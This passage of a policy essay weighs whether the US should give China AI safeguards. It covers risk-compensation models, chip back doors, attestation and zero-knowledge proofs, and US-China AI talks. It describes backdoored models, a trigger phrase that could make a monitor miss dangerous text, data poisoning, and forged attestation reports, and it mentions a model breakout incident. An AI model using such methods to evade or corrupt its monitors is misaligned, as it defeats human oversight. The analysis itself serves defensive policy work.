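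With a real gift, the giver already has the safeguard, so the gift makes safety easier only for the rival. The rival becomes a stronger competitor as well as a safer one. Spillover adds to the problem. When every team in the model knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 chooses *s* = 0.6 and has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the leader's gift shrinks that lead to 0.5, the leader cuts its own precautions and the chance rises to 50 percent.

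Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, do find risk compensation. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race but also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely.

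In one of the paper's examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3 on a scale where 1 means losing is as bad as a disaster. If each use of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states can hold off using it while one of them leads, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they become less careful. Below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states start using a version they had been avoiding. Once they are using it, every further safety improvement reduces the overall risk.

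Bitter rivals reach that point sooner. They are so afraid of losing that they use the dangerous version even when it is very unsafe, so making it safer mostly reduces the number of disasters. This supports telling the Soviets about locks so soon after the Cuban missile crisis. It also suggests that a small safety improvement is riskiest to share with a moderately hostile rival that is still holding back from using the dangerous version.

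Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Stafford's model, a capable state that is slightly behind a bitter rival may cut corners to catch up, and becomes more careful once it has caught up. Some capability spillover to that state could therefore reduce the danger. If the rivalry is milder or the weaker state is far behind, helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely.

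In another model, from Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), spillover is the purpose of sharing. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the other side gives up the most dangerous research. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that don't build bombs. Sharing knowledge can work where cash would not, because a state that receives knowledge could always rejoin the race. A state that takes money falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying. When winning matters a great deal, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. The model doesn't include spending on safety, and its leader gets a promise in return for sharing, unlike the Americans in 1962.

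These models can't establish whether giving China a particular safeguard would be safe. They use numbers chosen to show how the incentives work, and small changes can reverse the result. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know how advanced the other is and that a disaster is worse for each than losing. They also look at the least dangerous outcome that the incentives allow, so real governments might do worse.

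### What AI companies have done

There is little direct evidence of risk compensation in AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers should judge an AI system's safety in use, since operators may take more risks when they have better safety features. This is a reasonable expectation, but the paper bases it on the history of car safety. *Alignment Backfire* reports simulations in which groups of AI agents talk to one another in 16 languages. The simulations may show how safety training changes a model's behavior, but they don't show what a company or an army does after installing a safeguard.

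*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), also a theoretical paper, considers one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, probably because the first company then leaves more of the safety work to the second. A laboratory that received a good monitoring model might similarly put less effort into training its own models to behave.

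The companies' release decisions are better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons of mass destruction. It released the model with stronger protections, including its detectors. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, treating it as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If-then commitments make safeguards a condition for releasing more dangerous models. If the companies would otherwise have kept these models private, the safeguards led them to take an extra risk. Commercial pressure might have led them to release the models anyway, in which case the safeguards reduced the danger.

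A safeguard can make a rival bolder only if fear of accidents is holding the rival back now. DeepSeek released R1-0528 for anyone to download despite its weak protection against jailbreaks. Better filters would hardly make a company like that more willing to release models, and they could prevent some of the harm from the service it runs. Safeguards could do much more to embolden a military that keeps AI away from its weapons because it doesn't trust the technology. Outsiders can see what a company releases, but they would probably learn of a change in military use only much later, if at all.

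## Would a rival install a safeguard that came from its opponent?

A safeguard can change a rival's behavior only if the rival uses it, and a recent dispute over chips shows how suspicious a recipient can be. In mid-July 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume selling China the H20, a processor designed to stay within American export limits. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and American experts who, it said, considered tracking and remote shutdown to be mature technologies.

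Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip for which the government would have held copies of the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could get around the government's access, because the check value protecting it was only 16 bits long, so a computer could try all 65,536 possible values.

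The regulator published no evidence when it summoned Nvidia, and Nvidia had no way to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is unclear from the summons how much its officials feared a back door.

### Is a location check a back door?

The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, aims to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow inspections of the buildings that house the chips, company statements, or electronic pings that the chips must answer.

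A ping relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and returns. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, can't answer a server there in less than 38 milliseconds.

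The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, such tracking is possible, as Chinese officials said, but this isn't evidence that the H20 had it.

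The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, the last approval needed. One would ban selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was one of three bills under consideration for the package in November, so the location requirement is probably included, but Congress has yet to vote on the final text.

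Washington now licenses sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that few Chinese orders had come in, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips and didn't mention back doors.

A location check gives the maker less information than spyware would and less control than a kill switch would. But the chip has to answer messages from a server its owner doesn't run, using a key the owner can't read. The owner also can't easily rule out that a later update will make the chip act on other messages. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American nuclear locks, and it would apply equally to a donated chip with a built-in authorization gate.

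### How a recipient can check a gift

Software is easier to check than a chip because the giver can publish its source code for the recipient's engineers to read, but they may still miss something. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan planted a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, after about two years of helpful contributions to the project. The malicious code was disguised as test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged release. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that logins on his machine were taking half a second too long.

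Computers run compiled programs, so a giver could publish clean source code and supply a program made from something else. Reproducible builds let the recipient detect this. The giver specifies the exact compiler and settings, and the recipient compiles the published code independently. Each then computes a hash of their compiled program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. If the hashes match, the supplied program came from the published code.

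The compiler could still add a back door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert one into a login program and pass the same trick on to any new compiler it builds, even from clean source code. A laboratory can largely rule this out by repeating the build with an unrelated compiler.

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, shows how much independent inspection can achieve between parties that don't trust each other. From 2010 Huawei paid for a center in Banbury, England, where engineers with British security clearances examined its equipment. In 2018 the board overseeing the center said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the engineers couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running on British networks. The engineers also found many flaws, which British officials blamed on poor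 engineering rather than on the Chinese government.

Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, even though it had inspected the company's equipment for ten years. New American sanctions had forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials doubted that they could vouch for the redesigned products. The inspections had taught them a good deal about Huawei's earlier equipment, but that knowledge was little help in assessing the new designs.

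A recipient that builds the safeguard itself, as the Russians did with their TOBOS warhead monitors, avoids most of these problems. But even a published design can contain a trap. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that used two fixed constants. A year later Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict the generator's future output from a short sample. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency had arranged this, and NIST withdrew the method. A company that wrote its own program from the published standard would still have had the weakness, unless it also generated its own constants.

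| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open source code | What the programmers' instructions do | Well-disguised code, flaws nobody notices |
| Reproducible build | That the program came from that code | A back door in the code itself or in the compiler |
| Independent inspection | Flaws in the version inspected | Later versions, parts the inspectors can't examine |
| Home-made hardware | That the giver had no hand in making the device | A trap in the design, tampering by other suppliers |

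Domestically made AI chips also perform less well. Bessent thinks China's are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in believing that American export controls work. The gap matters when a safeguard's gate has to be inside the AI chip, but many safeguards, such as a halt system, can run on an ordinary server.

### Hidden behavior in a trained model

A monitoring model is harder to inspect than ordinary software, because engineers can read the short program that runs it and still not know what its billions of parameters will make it do.

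Reproducing the model from its training data is also difficult. Computers round off numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Training spreads additions over many processors, whose timing varies, so two runs on the same data usually produce slightly different models. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this slows training. The recipient would also need all the training data, which is what the giver of a weapons detector most wants to withhold.

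Testing the finished model may not reveal a back door either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. A monitor could similarly work well on every test yet ignore anything containing a particular phrase. If the phrase is ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, so testers won't find it by trying phrases at random.

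Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues reached a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In one of their constructions, a hidden part of the classifier checks each input for a digital signature from the back door's maker and changes the verdict if it finds one. They proved that if the signature scheme is secure, nobody can find an input that triggers the change just by querying the classifier. Someone who can read the classifier's parameters has a better chance of finding the back door, but they showed that even this isn't enough for some simple kinds of model.

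Researchers have had some success detecting hidden misbehavior by examining a model's internals. In 2024, Anthropic found that a simple probe of the activations of "sleeper agents", models trained to have back doors, could detect when they were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had built those models and knew they contained back doors. A Chinese laboratory examining an American monitor would not know whether it contained one, and a failed search would reassure the laboratory only a little.

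The giver may not know whether its safeguard contains a back door either. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 malicious documents to plant a back door in models of several sizes. The number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. The back door only made the models produce gibberish, but the experiment shows that an outsider who can get a few hundred documents into a monitor's training data might compromise it without its maker knowing, and the maker might then give it away in good faith.

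The Chinese laboratory can limit the damage by running the monitor on a machine with no outside connection, so that it can't report to its maker. A hidden phrase could still make the monitor either pass dangerous text or flag everything. Passing dangerous text would leave the laboratory no worse protected than before, provided that it has kept its other precautions. Flagging everything would act as a kill switch if the monitor can stop jobs. To prevent that, the laboratory could have its own staff or model review the cases the monitor flags and decide whether to stop a job, though this would slow its response to a real emergency.

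### How a giver can tell whether the safeguard is in use

The giver has a different worry, which is that the rival will accept the safeguard and leave it switched off. Engineers have two main ways to check this without taking over the rival's computers. The first is attestation, in which hardware produces a signed report of what it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
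2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads, including the safeguard.
3. An inspector sends the machine a random number, so that it can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the number together with the hashes. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.

Attestation already works on commercial AI systems. Since 2024, iPhones have sent Apple's more demanding AI requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. Nvidia's data-center chips have supported attestation since the H100, and in January 2026 the company announced a rack that extends this support to 72 processors working together. One such rack can run a large model, but training a large model takes many of them.

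These products mostly protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. Between rivals, the party under suspicion owns the machine and can attack it for as long as it likes. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, including keys for signing attestation reports. Someone with a signing key can forge a report that the safeguard is running.

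Honest reports also cover only the machines that send them. Suppose a laboratory runs 5 percent of its jobs without the monitor. An inspector who checks 50 jobs at random from the laboratory's list has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one unmonitored job, but only if the list includes every job. The chance falls to zero if the laboratory runs the unmonitored jobs in a building the inspector doesn't know about and leaves them off the list.

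The second method, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, switches them or not, then shows them to him again and asks whether she switched them. If the balls were the same color, he could only guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the colors differ, though she still doesn't know which ball is red.

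To use this with a monitoring model, the laboratory first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the model that the laboratory can't change later. For each conversation, it can then prove that the committed model produced a given score, without showing the inspector the conversation or the model's parameters. The proof relies on mathematics instead of a key inside a chip, so neither country has to trust the other's manufacturers.

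Such proofs take a great deal of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, when the run itself normally takes a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving a million conversations a day would take more than 10,000 processors, while proving one in every thousand would take about ten. Later systems are faster, and monitoring models are usually much smaller than the models they watch, so spot-checking a monitor is realistic well before proving everything a frontier model does.

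A proof that the monitor ran doesn't show that anyone acted on its verdict, or that the laboratory fed it real conversations. The laboratory would have to prove that the whole path from user to answer went through the monitor. Neither proof can reveal a second, secret system.

### Does a gift need verification at all?

In 1962 the Americans had no way to check whether the Soviets fitted locks, but they didn't need one because disclosure did them so little harm. Sharing a safeguard with capability spillover is different, because the rival can take the extra capability and ignore the safety. In the earlier example of Sheehan's imagined technique, sharing saved Americans $5 billion a year and cost them $2 billion. If they bear that cost whether or not the rival uses the technique for safety, sharing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival does so is above 40 percent.

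Verification also matters if the giver plans to rely on the rival's safeguard. An American government that believed Chinese agents had a working halt system might wait longer before treating a strange cyberattack as deliberate. Waiting could be a mistake if the agents had no such system. A giver that changes none of its own precautions can safely be wrong about what the rival has installed.

For some safeguards, outsiders can easily gather evidence of installation without the rival's consent. Anyone can send jailbreaks to a Chinese company's public service and see whether it refuses more of them after the company is given a filter than before, although Chinese political censorship can make the results hard to interpret. This test provides no evidence about a halt system inside a laboratory or a lock on a weapon.

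Demanding proof that a rival has installed a safeguard can also make the rival refuse it. The H20 summons followed American proposals to verify where chips were, and a request to verify what they were running would look worse to Beijing. A simple safeguard that Chinese engineers build for themselves raises no such fear, but the giver can't be sure they built it. If verification would make the rival refuse the safeguard, a giver with little to lose should probably accept the uncertainty.

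### What Washington and Beijing have set up

The US and Chinese governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but didn't formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Several accidents that summer gave both sides more reason to talk. Besides the OpenAI breakout in July, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents with models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

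On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

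Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two sides to acknowledge shared weaknesses but not to trust each other first. This is fair, because a warning installs nothing on the other side's computers. But the receiver still has to believe the warning, and someone has to answer the call. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

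Two months after the proposal, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were also missing from the plan. This is a serious gap, since the companies run the models and would usually be the first to know that one had escaped.

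Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails." Bessent gave the clearest account of what this covers, saying the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to major military operations, which may not cover smaller ones. Either version goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement is still a rule with nothing to enforce it, and Bessent described no way of checking that either side follows it.

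The nearest thing to sharing a safeguard was an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," which Bessent said on November 10 he expected from the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could include a description of how to build a tripwire, which is roughly what the Soviets received about locks. As of early December, neither government had announced that the exchange had taken place, or that one had given the other an authorization gate, a danger test or a monitoring model. The channel is for warnings about accidents, which usually come after safeguards have failed.
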